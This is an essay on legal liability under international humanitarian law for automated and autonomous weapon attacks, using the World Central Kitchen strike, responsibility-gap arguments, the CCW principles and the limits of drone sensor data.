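# The Human Decision-Maker in Automated Weapons and Liability under International Humanitarian Law

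## Human roles in an attack and the law that governs it

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties to an armed conflict fight. It applies to attacks with automated weapons just as it does to attacks with rifles. Many governments and lawyers hold that automated weapons raise no insurmountable problem of liability, meaning legal answerability for a violation, as long as a person makes the final decision to attack. That person often sits far from the target and knows it only through sensors, software and a data link, which carries sensor data to the operator and commands back to the weapon.

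### A remote strike from sensor to release

On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones fired on three vehicles of World Central Kitchen (WCK), a US-based food charity, and killed seven people working for the charity in Gaza. The Australian government appointed Mark Binskin, a former chief of the Australian defence force, to examine Israel's response. Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) published his detailed account as the *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel’s Response* (2024). To prepare it, Binskin met the head of the Israeli inquiry and watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video, without sound.

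The charity had given the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) details of its vehicles, staff and route in advance. Those details went into an annex to the operations order but never reached the brigade or the drone operator. Two drones began to follow the convoy after it left the jetty where it had loaded food. A local guard on top of a truck fired into the air. The drone operator saw this on video, and the brigade's fire support commander, a major, took it as a sign that Hamas was hijacking the convoy. At the warehouse, 15 to 20 people moved around the escort vehicles, and the brigade counted two to four of them as gunmen. It asked for permission to strike there, but higher command refused because the aid trucks were too close. The division commander barred further strikes around humanitarian convoys that night.

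As people got into the cars to leave, a drone operator wrongly reported that one of the charity's drivers was putting a gun into a vehicle. The guards drove north in their own car, while the three WCK vehicles went west to the coast and then turned south. Brigade staff reasoned that the situation had changed once the cars were away from the warehouse. Between 23:09 and 23:13 the drones hit the vehicles one after another, as survivors of the first two strikes moved into the next car.

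The charity's logos were on the roofs, but the drone operators could not see them at night. The brigade identified the gunmen as Hamas from the video feed alone. Meanwhile, liaison officers were trying to reach the charity's team, eventually through its US headquarters. A worker in Gaza wrote to headquarters that the guards carried "fake guns", and headquarters told the liaison officers that it had made contact and would deal with the guns after the delivery. That exchange seems to have continued after the missiles struck.

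In this case, people did the watching, reporting and approving, and no machine chose the target. Who is liable if the person who approved the attack had misleading information?

Israel has so far held nobody criminally liable. Within days, the military's chief of staff dismissed the major and the brigade's chief of staff, a reserve colonel, and reprimanded three more senior officers. On 19 August 2026, the IDF announced in *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) that its chief prosecutor had found "serious failures" but no reasonable suspicion of a crime, and would not open a criminal investigation. (The announcement gives the dismissed major's post as humanitarian assistance officer, while Binskin gives it as fire support commander.) The foreign ministries of Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom called the decision "shameful" in a joint statement, DFAT's *Israel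 closing the investigation into strikes on World Central Kitchen convoy* (2026).

The facts remain in dispute. World Central Kitchen (2026) rejects the account of a mistaken identification and says the military had "full visual clarity" on marked vehicles and knew who was in them. The prosecutor's reasoning also relies on the cars' departure from the agreed route, whereas Binskin judged that the officers had decided to strike before the cars turned south. Bad data may also have been only part of the cause. In a Guardian investigation published in the Irish Examiner as *'Guilt by association'*, Nochi Mendel, the colonel who ordered the strikes, said the aid workers became targets because they had "mixed together" with armed men whom he took for Hamas. Other officers described this as a common way of designating targets. If so, a sharper image would have corrected the mistaken sighting of a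 gun, but not Mendel's rule of treating everyone near an armed man as a target.

### Human in, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the human role by its place in the "loop", the sequence that runs from finding a target to hitting it. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that specific attack. The American MQ-9 Reaper, for example, has a ground crew that flies the aircraft, watches its video and releases the missile. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, has a mode in which it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles within seconds, and the crew halts it if something is wrong. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the weapon's attacks after activation. Israel's Harpy, once launched, circles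 over an area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives onto the transmitter.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This is essentially the definition in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and it covers both the Phalanx in automatic mode and the Harpy. A supervised weapon still counts, because it can attack without input from its supervisor. Lundgren and Wood point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the definition therefore covers weapons that armies have had for decades, including anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines.

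The directive has a separate term, semi-autonomous, for weapons meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. People mix these categories up. *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Boutin, 2021), a paper for a Dutch government advisory committee, lists semi-autonomous weapons as a type of autonomous weapon, although the definition it quotes would exclude them. The American wording may also change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

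How an autonomous weapon finds its target matters for the law. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) describes two features. The weapon works from a target profile, a set of technical indicators that its makers or users have programmed and its sensors can recognise, such as a type of radar signal. The surroundings also partly trigger the attack, when something in them matches the profile. The user can therefore decide well in advance to apply force, based on assumptions about what the place will look like later, and may not know the exact target, location or time. Deciding in advance is an advantage where an enemy jams communications, but it also means that the last person to decide may know less about the target than the officers in Gaza did.

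States have argued for years over how to define autonomous weapons, mainly in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening. A system still meets this definition when an operator has set the target's parameters in advance; if it did not, a state could avoid the label by entering a target profile.

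In 2026 the group agreed on a version of the definition that adds a reference to loss of life. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), calls the group's definition workable and does not want any state to narrow it. Lundgren and Wood think it is still too broad because it would cover a system built only to shoot down missiles, whose falling debris can kill people. A definition can also be too narrow. The British defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which made it easy to declare that Britain had no autonomous weapons.

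A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person selects the target and releases the missile, even if its flight is highly automated. A decision-support system, which is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets, is not one either, because a person still decides whether to attack. Both keep a human in the loop, but that human works from limited data. Boutin describes a soldier whose software has picked a target from millions of data points in a split second, leaving the soldier little information that a human mind can use and little time to use it. An officer who acts on the words "armed man" is in much the same position whether a drone operator or a program supplied them. The line between software and weapon may shift. CSIS discusses treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system.

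### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three principles govern who and what an attacker may hit. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and standing next to a gunman does not count as direct participation. An attacker who is in doubt about whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one.

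Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so an attack may have been proportionate even if it killed many civilians whose deaths nobody could have foreseen, or unlawful even if by luck it killed none.

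Precautions are the steps that attackers must take, before and during an attack, to find out whether it is lawful and to reduce harm to civilians. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* explains that the defending side also has duties, such as the duty to avoid placing military objects close to civilian ones, which it should follow. For remote attacks, precautions are the most important of the three principles because they govern how attackers gather information, and so determine how good the picture on the screen has to be.

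### Article 57, duty by duty

The main text on precautions is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for international armed conflicts. Queguiner, reviewing the attacker's obligations in the ICRC's law journal, treats it as their primary source. The first paragraph of Article 57 requires the parties to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects in all military operations, and later paragraphs set out specific duties for attacks.

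Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, that it has no special protection, and that the Protocol does not forbid attacking it. States commonly read "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. An attacker need not be certain, but one who could have checked and did not has breached the duty, even if the target turns out to be military.

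In the WCK case, the approved movement plan was in an annex inside the same regional command, so checking it seems to have been feasible for the army as a whole. It is less clear whether it was feasible for one major at a screen who had never received the annex. A strike in Khan Yunis in February 2024 raised the same difficulty. According to the IDF, troops fired a shell at a dark building that overlooked their route, killing two women and injuring seven other people. The building belonged to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. The troops did not have the latest information on it and, coming from behind, could not see the sign on its front. As in the WCK case, prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation.

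Planners and deciders must also take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. They might choose a smaller warhead, a different angle of approach or a later hour. With an autonomous weapon, the choice of means includes the target profile, the area in which the weapon may search and how long it stays active. The user influences the attack mainly through these settings. The same people must decide against any attack that they expect to cause excessive civilian harm, so they must apply the proportionality rule during planning.

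Once an attack is under way, the duty is to cancel or suspend it if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Binskin attributes the strike on the first of the three cars, which probably killed one person, to a mistaken identification and a failure to follow the intent of the division commander's order. He attributes the other six deaths to a breach of the IDF's own rules of engagement, because the brigade did not identify its targets again before it fired on the second and third cars. Those rules are internal orders, but like the duty to suspend, they required the officers to stop and look again.

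It is less clear to whom the error must become apparent. Evidence of it may be visible in the data without being apparent to the person who has the power to stop the attack. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, an inspector general studied the video and found evidence of a child at the compound two minutes before the launch. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he did so away from the pressure of the moment. The teams that operated the surveillance platforms could add context for the strike cell only through a secure chat.

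Attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. A strike that depends on surprise usually falls under this exception. When attacking any of several military objectives would yield a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

### Whom the rules bind

The duties to verify, to choose means carefully and to refrain from disproportionate attacks fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC's online casebook lists these as additional obligations of planners and deciders, and lists cancellation and warning as general obligations. The cancellation rule does not specify who must act, so on a natural reading it applies to anyone able to call off the attack, including the operator who controls the weapon's release.

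How far down the hierarchy "decide" reaches is disputed. When they joined the Protocol, some states declared that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given level. A contribution to a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) finds no reason for that limit in the Protocol's text. On its reading, the duties fall on whoever has the authority and the practical capability to take the precaution, and they continue up to and sometimes during the attack. This seems the better reading for remote strikes, where one person sees the video, another interprets it and a third gives the order. An awkward consequence is that an operator with authority to fire but no access to the movement plan owes only the checks he or she can make, and the rest of the duty belongs to people who never saw the target.

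It is unsettled whether a human must make the decision at all. Boulanin and colleagues found no general answer in IHL on how much human involvement it requires. Some states and experts think IHL is concerned only with effects, so any combination of people and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful. Others think it also requires evaluations and judgements by humans. Boulanin and colleagues nevertheless consider the use of a weapon lawful only if its users can foresee its effects, limit them as the law requires, and trace them back to a responsible person.

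Several military powers are not party to the Protocol, including the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye. But the ICRC holds that the core duties of Article 57 are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty, and the US military accepts a duty to take feasible precautions in its own manual. Israeli officials told Binskin that in Gaza they apply the targeting rules for international conflicts, whatever the legal character of the war there. He found their view of precautions in line with that of Australia, which is a party to the Protocol.

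### The kinds of liability

An operator who breaches these rules commits a war crime only if he or she also had the required mental element, or mens rea, which an honest mistake of fact can negate. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. A state is responsible for the violations of its armed forces and owes reparation for them, even if no court has convicted an individual. As Boutin notes, these forms of liability can all apply to the same strike.

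Military discipline is a separate matter and is often the only sanction that follows. Binskin compares the WCK case with the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed many civilians. Investigators there found culpable conduct that did not meet the requirements for a charge of unlawful killing. The American military responded with suspensions, removal from command, letters of reprimand and formal counselling.

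## The argument that a human decision-maker keeps liability intact

A soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian can stand trial for it, and so can the officer who gave the order. Some philosophers think that when a machine chooses the target, there will be a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly or lawfully be held responsible for serious harm. The usual remedy is the principle of human decision authority, under which a person must always make the final decision to attack.

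### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the gap in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*, an article about learning machines in general. People ordinarily blame a machine's maker or user for the damage it does because they assume that one of the two controls it. For Matthias, control requires knowing the relevant facts, including how the machine is likely to behave, and being free to act on them. This assumption fails for a machine that keeps learning in use, because its behaviour comes to depend on what it has encountered since it left the factory, and neither maker nor user can predict it. Some of these machines learn by trial and error, so mistakes are part of their normal working and do not prove that anyone built them carelessly. Matthias thought that society could either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with harms for which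 nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an AI-directed aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow holds that an army can fight justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes, and he considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be responsible.

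The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and an army that uses it anyway has accepted the risk. The more a machine chooses for itself, the less its choices can be attributed to the programmers. Sparrow compares them to parents, who are not responsible for what their grown children do after leaving home.

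A commanding officer who fires a long-range missile accepts that it may land in the wrong place and is responsible if it does. Sparrow thinks that as weapons become more autonomous, it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible in the same way, because the officer's orders no longer determine what the weapon attacks. Blaming the machine would make sense only if we could punish it, and we can punish only something that can suffer. Sparrow concludes that it would be unethical to use such weapons.

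The step about the officer is the weakest in Sparrow's argument. Someone who sends out a weapon knowing that nobody can predict its targets has made a blameworthy choice, whatever the weapon then does. Sparrow's aircraft also differs greatly from the weapons now in service. It acts for reasons of its own, whereas a Harpy dives at any radar signal that matches a set profile, and the officer who launched it knew the profile and chose the area. A weapon whose target recognition was trained on examples falls between the two. Its user knows what kind of object it should attack, but not everything it will mistake for one. The gap in responsibility therefore widens as the user becomes less able to predict what the weapon will do.

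### The reply, step by step

The reply that many governments and lawyers give is to keep a person in charge of the decision that Sparrow's officer had handed over. Spelled out, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Only persons and states have duties under the law of war, so blame can never pass to a machine.
2. A person takes the final decision to attack.
3. That person can know and control what the weapon does.
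4. Therefore every unlawful attack has an author who can answer for it.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, and Sparrow himself relies on something like it when he rules out punishing the machine. Whether premise 2 holds depends on the weapon's design and the crew's orders. An army can build a weapon that, like the Reaper, does not fire until someone approves the target, and it can forbid crews to bypass the approval. But when several people divide the work, as they did in the strike on the World Central Kitchen convoy, it may still be hard to say which of them took the "final" decision.

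The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which in turn depends on information. The premise combines control of the weapon with knowledge of the target, but a person can have the first without the second. A drone crew may be able to hit the exact car they chose, and to steer the missile away until the last seconds, without knowing who is in the car. The weapon gives them physical control, but their knowledge comes from sensors, software, a data link and other people's reports. If any of these is wrong, the crew still makes the decision, but bases it on a false picture of the situation.

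The word "can" in premise 3 is also ambiguous. It may mean that the person actually had an accurate picture of the target, or only that he or she could have asked for one. Similarly, to "answer for" an attack in the conclusion may mean explaining it to an inquiry and perhaps losing one's post, or it may mean criminal punishment. A person who decides with accurate knowledge can be criminally liable, while a person who merely had some chance to find out more will have to explain the decision but may well be acquitted by a criminal court. After the convoy strike, officers answered in the first sense but were not criminally punished. Anyone who cites the human decision as proof of liability needs to say which sense they mean.

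The reply does answer Sparrow's argument. He excuses the officer because the officer did not choose the target, and an operator who approves each target has chosen it. The reply is less successful against Matthias, who holds that control requires knowledge of the facts. An operator relying on false information lacks that knowledge, just as the owner of a learning machine does. There may then still be a responsibility gap, but between the sensor and the operator instead of between the commander and the weapon.

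### German advice to parliament, 2008 to 2016

The German parliament received an early and fairly detailed version of this debate through its Office of Technology Assessment (TAB), which advises members on the effects of new technology. *Stand und Perspektiven der militärischen Nutzung von unbemannten Systemen* (Altmann, Alwardt and colleagues, 2013) is an expert study on the state and prospects of unmanned military systems that was delivered to TAB in September 2008. The legal part of TAB's final report, *Stand und Perspektiven der militärischen Nutzung unbemannter Systeme* (Petermann and Grünwald, 2011), draws heavily on that study. Philipp Stroh, a main contributor to the study's chapter on arms control and the law of war, later wrote a dissertation on unmanned combat aircraft. Because these three works are connected, their agreement carries less weight than agreement among three independent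 sources would.

Altmann and colleagues want a human to keep control of the weapon because attacks require legal evaluation. The operator should monitor the vehicle as far as possible and have wide powers to intervene, and any artificial intelligence on board should remain tied to human responsibility. In their recommendations they write that selecting a target and taking the final decision ("Letztentscheidung") always involve value judgements, which fully autonomous systems cannot make. They did not expect machines to distinguish fighters from civilians, except in very simple situations, for at least 20 years. They also saw military pressure towards autonomy, since keeping a human in the loop will sometimes take too much time.

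They consider, as lawyers, Sparrow's three candidates for liability: the programmer, the officer and the machine. A programmer is responsible for a wrongful attack only if a programming error caused it. If there was no such error, and the programmer told the military everything the system might do, responsibility probably passes to the user. They consider it inappropriate in general to hold the officer responsible, because a fully autonomous system can find and change its own targets and so start a chain of events the officer never planned. But an officer who could foresee that the attack would turn out unlawful should not have used the system, and may be responsible for having done so. They rule out holding the machine responsible, at least for any technology they could foresee, because responsibility requires the ability to have acted otherwise. They conclude that the current law of war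 does not justify the use of fully autonomous systems.

This conclusion goes further than the argument supports. A weapon does not become unlawful merely because some of its errors would leave no individual to punish. If it did, ordinary missiles would be unlawful too, since they sometimes stray through nobody's fault. Under the qualification about foreseeable outcomes, the officer also remains liable in the most blatant cases. Altmann and colleagues point out a few pages later that a state is responsible under international law when its people break the rules with unmanned systems.

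Their other objection is stronger. Using a weapon where it cannot distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones is unlawful, no matter who would answer for it. This seems to have been their real objection, because they recommend banning fully autonomous systems only to the extent that, and for as long as, such systems cannot comply with the rules on targeting and precautions as humans can. Better machines would remove this objection but not Sparrow's, because somebody would still have to answer for the remaining mistakes.

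Altmann and colleagues argue by elimination that nobody could properly answer for the acts of a fully autonomous system. This does not establish that somebody always can when a person decides, and a footnote in their study gives reason for caution. They observe there that a distant operator has far less information than troops at the scene, and that video only partly makes up for this. In several cases, civilians have died because someone mistook them for terrorists, when soldiers on the ground could have arrested them and checked their identities. Elsewhere in the study, they call compliance with the rule of distinction doubtful even for remotely controlled armed systems. The footnote does not discuss whether an operator who misidentifies a civilian in this way should be punished.

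Petermann and Grünwald retell the argument in 2011 but attribute its conclusion to the expert study. They say the argument assumes that every military chain of action must contain a person who is responsible for what happens and whom a court can punish for misconduct. In their description, this person must interpret the data relevant to the attack and assess under international law whether the people targeted are enemy fighters, whether civilians are reasonably safe, and whether the expected harm is proportionate to the military advantage. They cite the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who argues that this requires not only an overview of the situation but also a judgment of what other people intend and are likely to do next. In their view, no algorithm can do the weighing, because it is qualitative and concerns the future.

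This passage comes closer to stating premise 3 than any other in the German texts. The person who interprets the data is responsible, so the case for responsibility depends partly on the quality of the data. Petermann and Grünwald therefore say that an operator needs powerful sensors, a robust communications link, and an interface that delivers everything relevant to a responsible decision.

Petermann and Grünwald report disagreement over whether remote operators get the information they need. Some authors hold that modern sensors often outdo the human senses and that distance lets operators decide under less stress. Others reply that operators lack information and that Predator pilots in Nevada suffer stress comparable to that of fighter pilots. Petermann and Grünwald lean towards the first view. They write that a drone circling for hours gives a relatively reliable picture, and that the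 technical conditions for deciding whether to attack or break off are good on the whole. They quote a manual on air warfare from a Harvard University programme, which says that remote operators may judge more reliably than aircrews who face enemy defences. But they warn against concluding that better technology guarantees lawful attacks.

The two sides partly make different comparisons. The manual compares the drone operator with a pilot under fire, while the 2008 footnote compares the operator with a soldier who can walk up and ask for papers. An operator may well know more than the pilot and less than the soldier. Liability depends on what the particular operator knew, or could have found out, about the particular target, so neither comparison settles it.

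In *Status quo and perspectives of the military use of unmanned systems*, the English summary of TAB's report to parliament, Petermann and Grünwald (2011) leave open "whether and to what extent" human decision-makers can live up to their responsibilities when they work with technical and increasingly autonomous systems. TAB therefore did not tell parliament that a human decision-maker solves the problem. Petermann and Grünwald expect that the traditional categories of legal and moral action will need rethinking, and not only for soldiers. Their proposals for an international manual include duties on the operator to act and the technical means to intervene.

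Stroh (2016), in *Humanitär-völkerrechtliche Rahmenbedingungen für den Einsatz luftgestützter unbemannter militärischer Kampfsysteme im bewaffneten Konflikt*, asks how much human control the law requires rather than who is liable without a human. He finds that existing law adequately covers the drone, its ground station, its data link and its crew, apart from gaps in the less extensive rules for non-international conflicts. Growing automation worries him most because it raises questions about responsibility and distinction. He considers a general ban on unmanned combat aircraft neither useful nor realistic.

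Stroh also discusses "information overload" under the Article 57 duty to do everything feasible, alongside the duty to break off an attack. This adds to the 2008 worry about operators who see too little. An operator with six video feeds and a scrolling chat window may have the decisive fact on the screen and miss it. Premise 3 then fails even though the link has delivered all the information.

### The official version of 2019

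The expert group under the CCW agreed on ten guiding principles for autonomous weapons in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019, and the treaty's member states endorsed the list that November. The list is not binding, but it is the closest thing to an official statement of the argument. The states agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". They also agreed to ensure accountability under international law, including by operating such weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control", and to avoid describing the technology as if it were human.

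These statements correspond closely to premises 1 and 2, but the list has much less on premise 3. The principle added in 2019 is that interaction between humans and machines should ensure that the use of the weapons complies with international law. The quality and extent of that interaction depend on the operational context and on the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. None of the eleven principles specifies what the person must know about a target before deciding.

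The principles also do not require a person to approve each attack. They refer to decisions on the use of weapons and to responsibility across a weapon's whole life cycle, so a state could argue that the human decision came when its engineers set the target profile or when an officer launched the weapon. Supporters of human approval for every strike and supporters of fully autonomous weapons can both accept this wording, which probably helped the states reach agreement. As a result, the principles cannot settle whether liability needs a human in the loop.

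Grünwald and Kehl (2020) take up this weakness in a later TAB report, *Autonome Waffensysteme*. They ask what minimum of human control would keep legal and ethical responsibility clear at all times. They consider the common "human in the loop" assumption, that it is enough if a human triggers the weapon, far too crude to establish who is the author of an act, or who is responsible for it, when people work with ever more intelligent machines. This is a somewhat firmer answer to a question that Grünwald had left open in the 2011 report, which he co-wrote.

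Grünwald and Kehl describe an alternative called meaningful human control, which many campaign groups and a number of states favour. It permits an attack only if a human starts it deliberately, has adequate information about its purpose, effects and context, and belongs to a chain of people who can be held to account. Supporters of the principle of human decision authority usually assume premise 3, that the person knows enough, whereas supporters of meaningful human control would forbid the attack if the person did not. The United States rejects the concept and prefers to speak of appropriate levels of human judgement. It argues that less human involvement is sometimes preferable because autonomous functions can be faster and more precise.

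### Whether liability needs a human in the loop

The four-step argument, if sound, shows that a human decision is enough for liability. It does not show that liability requires one, although defenders of the principle often move from the first claim to the second. Several lawyers deny the second claim outright.

In *Out of the Loop* (2013), the American military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argue that people are always involved in the use of a weapon, even a fully autonomous one. Someone has to set the limits within which it works and decide to use it in a particular place. In their view, these people can be liable for what follows. Suppose an officer knows that a weapon cannot tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle and sends it over farmland at harvest time. The officer is at fault for launching it, even if nobody approved the attack on a particular tractor.

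Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, also holds that existing law can hold liable those who deploy such weapons. His article *The Concept of 'the Human' in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) is mainly about the imaginary soldier with whom critics compare the machine, who sees accurately, reasons calmly and is never carried away by fear or anger. Heller draws on psychological research to argue that real soldiers in combat are nothing like this, and that machines may come to follow the law better than human soldiers do.

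*Mind the Gap* (2015), an earlier report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, takes the opposite view on liability. It accepts that a commander who uses an autonomous weapon to commit a crime is guilty of that crime, but regards such cases as rare. It argues that in the ordinary case the commander deploys the weapon in good faith, the weapon does something nobody intended, and the commander, programmers and manufacturers are all likely to escape liability. The American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposes "war torts" for such cases, under which states would have to pay for the harm.

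Much of this dispute depends on what is meant by saying that deployers "can" be liable. Schmitt, Thurnher and Heller are right that such liability is possible, and the tractor example seems enough to show it, so liability does not strictly depend on a human in the loop. Their critics are right that deployers will often not be liable, because the more reliable a weapon has proved in testing, the less anyone can blame the officer who trusted it. Heller's comparison with real soldiers does not resolve this problem. If machines make fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers do, that is a strong reason to use them, but it does not establish who is liable to the victims of the remaining attacks.

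Heller could fairly reply that the victims of human error are often no better off. When a soldier honestly mistakes a farmer for a gunman, usually nobody is convicted. This gap between harm and punishment is much older than autonomous weapons, so critics should compare the new gap with the old one instead of with a world in which someone is always punished.

Liability can exist without a human in the loop, but the main benefit of having one is that someone makes a decision about a particular target. An operator who approves a strike has beliefs about a specific car and specific people, while an officer who launches an autonomous weapon has beliefs about a type of target and an area. Investigators can ask what the operator saw, when, and what it seemed to show, which makes it easier to prove that someone meant to hit civilians or knew that civilians were there. Having an operator also gives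 one more person the chance to refuse.

Requiring a human decision does most to preserve liability when the person knew the truth. It does less when the person was careless, because much then depends on whether the law punishes carelessness, and it may do nothing when the person made a reasonable judgement on wrong data. For example, an officer might launch a well-tested autonomous weapon that mistakes a minibus full of civilians for a military vehicle. In a second case, an operator might approve a strike on such a minibus because the same software labelled it as military and the video was too poor to show otherwise. A court might convict neither person, even though the second strike had a human in the loop. The operator's approval would strengthen the case for liability only if the operator had some real means of discovering the mistake.

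## What the data link lets the operator see

An operator can discover a mistake about a target only from what appears on the screen, unless someone else points it out. A camera measures light or heat from one patch of ground, a processor compresses the images, and a radio or satellite link transmits them. Software may add labels before the images are displayed. Every step loses some information, and the law may require the operator to make a judgement that depends on the missing information.

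### Pixels, heat and the edge of the frame

An example with invented numbers gives a sense of scale. Suppose a drone's camera looks down on a street from 5 km away through a lens with a focal length of 500 mm. The light-sensitive cells on its chip, the pixels, sit 5 micrometres apart, a distance that engineers call the pixel pitch. The patch of ground that one pixel covers is its footprint:

footprint = range × pixel pitch ÷ focal length = 5,000 m × 0.000005 m ÷ 0.5 m = 0.05 m

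Each pixel blends together everything within a 5 cm square. A person 0.5 m wide is 10 pixels across, and a small child 0.3 m wide is 6. A rifle and a walking stick might both be 18 pixels long and one pixel wide.

Engineers often judge such figures by the Johnson criteria, which John Johnson worked out for the US Army in 1958 by testing what observers could make out in images of vehicles and people. In pixels, his results mean that an observer recognises the kind of object, such as a person or a car, about half the time when its narrowest side spans some 8 pixels. To identify it more closely, for example as a man or a woman, the observer needs about 13. At 10 pixels, an operator can tell more often than not that somebody is in the street, but cannot reliably say who. The child spans fewer than 8 pixels, so the operator would recognise a person there less than half the time.

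Higher image resolution would help settle physical facts, such as whether a man is holding a rifle, but not whether he is a combatant or a civilian. A farmer guarding his herd with a rifle and a fighter carrying the same model can look identical even in a perfect photograph.

At night the operator often depends on infrared, which records differences in temperature. Colours and lettering largely disappear, so the operator loses some of the signs people use to show that they are protected. A soldier who wants to surrender may wave a white cloth, but a cloth at air temperature hardly stands out in infrared. A raised arm, perhaps 10 cm thick, is two pixels wide. Drone video usually has no sound, so the operator cannot hear anyone shout. The law protects a person who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, but a camera 5 km away may not show a gesture that would be clear to someone across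 the street.

The size of the frame also limits what the operator can see. The camera in the example has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and covers 96 m by 54 m. Zooming in until a person spans 13 pixels shrinks the frame to about 74 m across. Proportionality requires a forecast of harm to everyone near the target, including people outside the picture. Suppose the operator aims at the centre of the wider frame and the missile flies for 20 seconds. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m per second covers 30 m, enough to reach the point of impact from beyond the frame's upper edge. To make a sound forecast, the operator has to zoom out or use a second camera before firing, but zooming out reduces the detail visible on the target.

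### Compression and delay

Raw colour video of this size, at 24 bits per pixel and 30 frames per second, takes about 1.5 Gbit/s. If the link carries 5 Mbit/s, the onboard processor must compress the video by about 300 to 1, which leaves an average of 0.08 bits per pixel.

Compression can be this drastic because most of a picture barely changes from one frame to the next. The processor sends a full picture only occasionally, and in between it mainly sends descriptions of what has moved. This works fairly well for a quiet street with one man walking through it, but when the camera swings round or dust blows across the scene, everything changes at once and the picture breaks up into blocks. The processor also discards fine detail, so small, faint objects such as a rifle barrel or a child standing close to an adult are among the first to disappear. These details matter for deciding who is a civilian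 and how many bystanders there are.

More bandwidth helps, but demand for it also grows. Petermann and Grünwald reported in 2011 that images combining a wide field of view, high resolution and several spectral bands had already pushed the available bandwidth to its limits. A feed may also lose more quality each time a network passes it on, so copies of the same footage differ. Anyone who later judges an operator's decision needs the version that was on the operator's screen, because the file stored on the aircraft may be much sharper.

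Suppose also that the picture arrives 1.5 seconds late. A hop through a high-orbit satellite accounts for about a quarter of a second, and processing and relays take the rest. A car moving at 15 m per second is by then 22.5 m from where the screen shows it, nearly a quarter of the frame's width. Automatic tracking on the aircraft can keep the aim on the car, so the delay harms the operator's judgement more than the aim. A man may drop his rifle and raise his hands one second before the operator fires, and the screen will still show him armed at the moment of firing.

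Delay also shortens the time in which an operator can call off an attack. If the order to steer the missile away takes another 1.5 seconds to travel back, even an operator who reacts instantly cannot respond in time to anything that happens in the last three seconds of flight. The duty to suspend an attack applies when an error becomes apparent, and here it cannot become apparent in time. But the planners know about the delay beforehand, so as part of their duty to choose means and methods with care, they can wait until the car is on an empty road.

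A frozen picture may be worse than a blank one, because the operator can mistake it for a live view of a street where nothing is happening. Jamming can cut the link altogether.

### What a software label is worth

Software can draw a box around a figure on the screen and label it "armed" or "fighter". Maya Brehm, writing in 2019 for the British organisation Article 36, argues that the categories such software uses do not match the legal ones well enough. A sensor can detect shapes, clothing and gestures, but membership of an armed group and direct participation in hostilities depend on context and require value judgements. She writes that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make someone a lawful target, even combined with data on the person's dress, height and location. Her paper is about weapons that attack without a human check, but the same problem arises when the label appears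 on an operator's screen.

Even a label that matched the law would often be wrong where fighters are rare. In another invented example, 10 of a town's 1,000 people are fighters. A classifier, a program that sorts people into categories, flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It therefore flags 9 fighters and about 50 others, so only about 15% of the people it flags are fighters.

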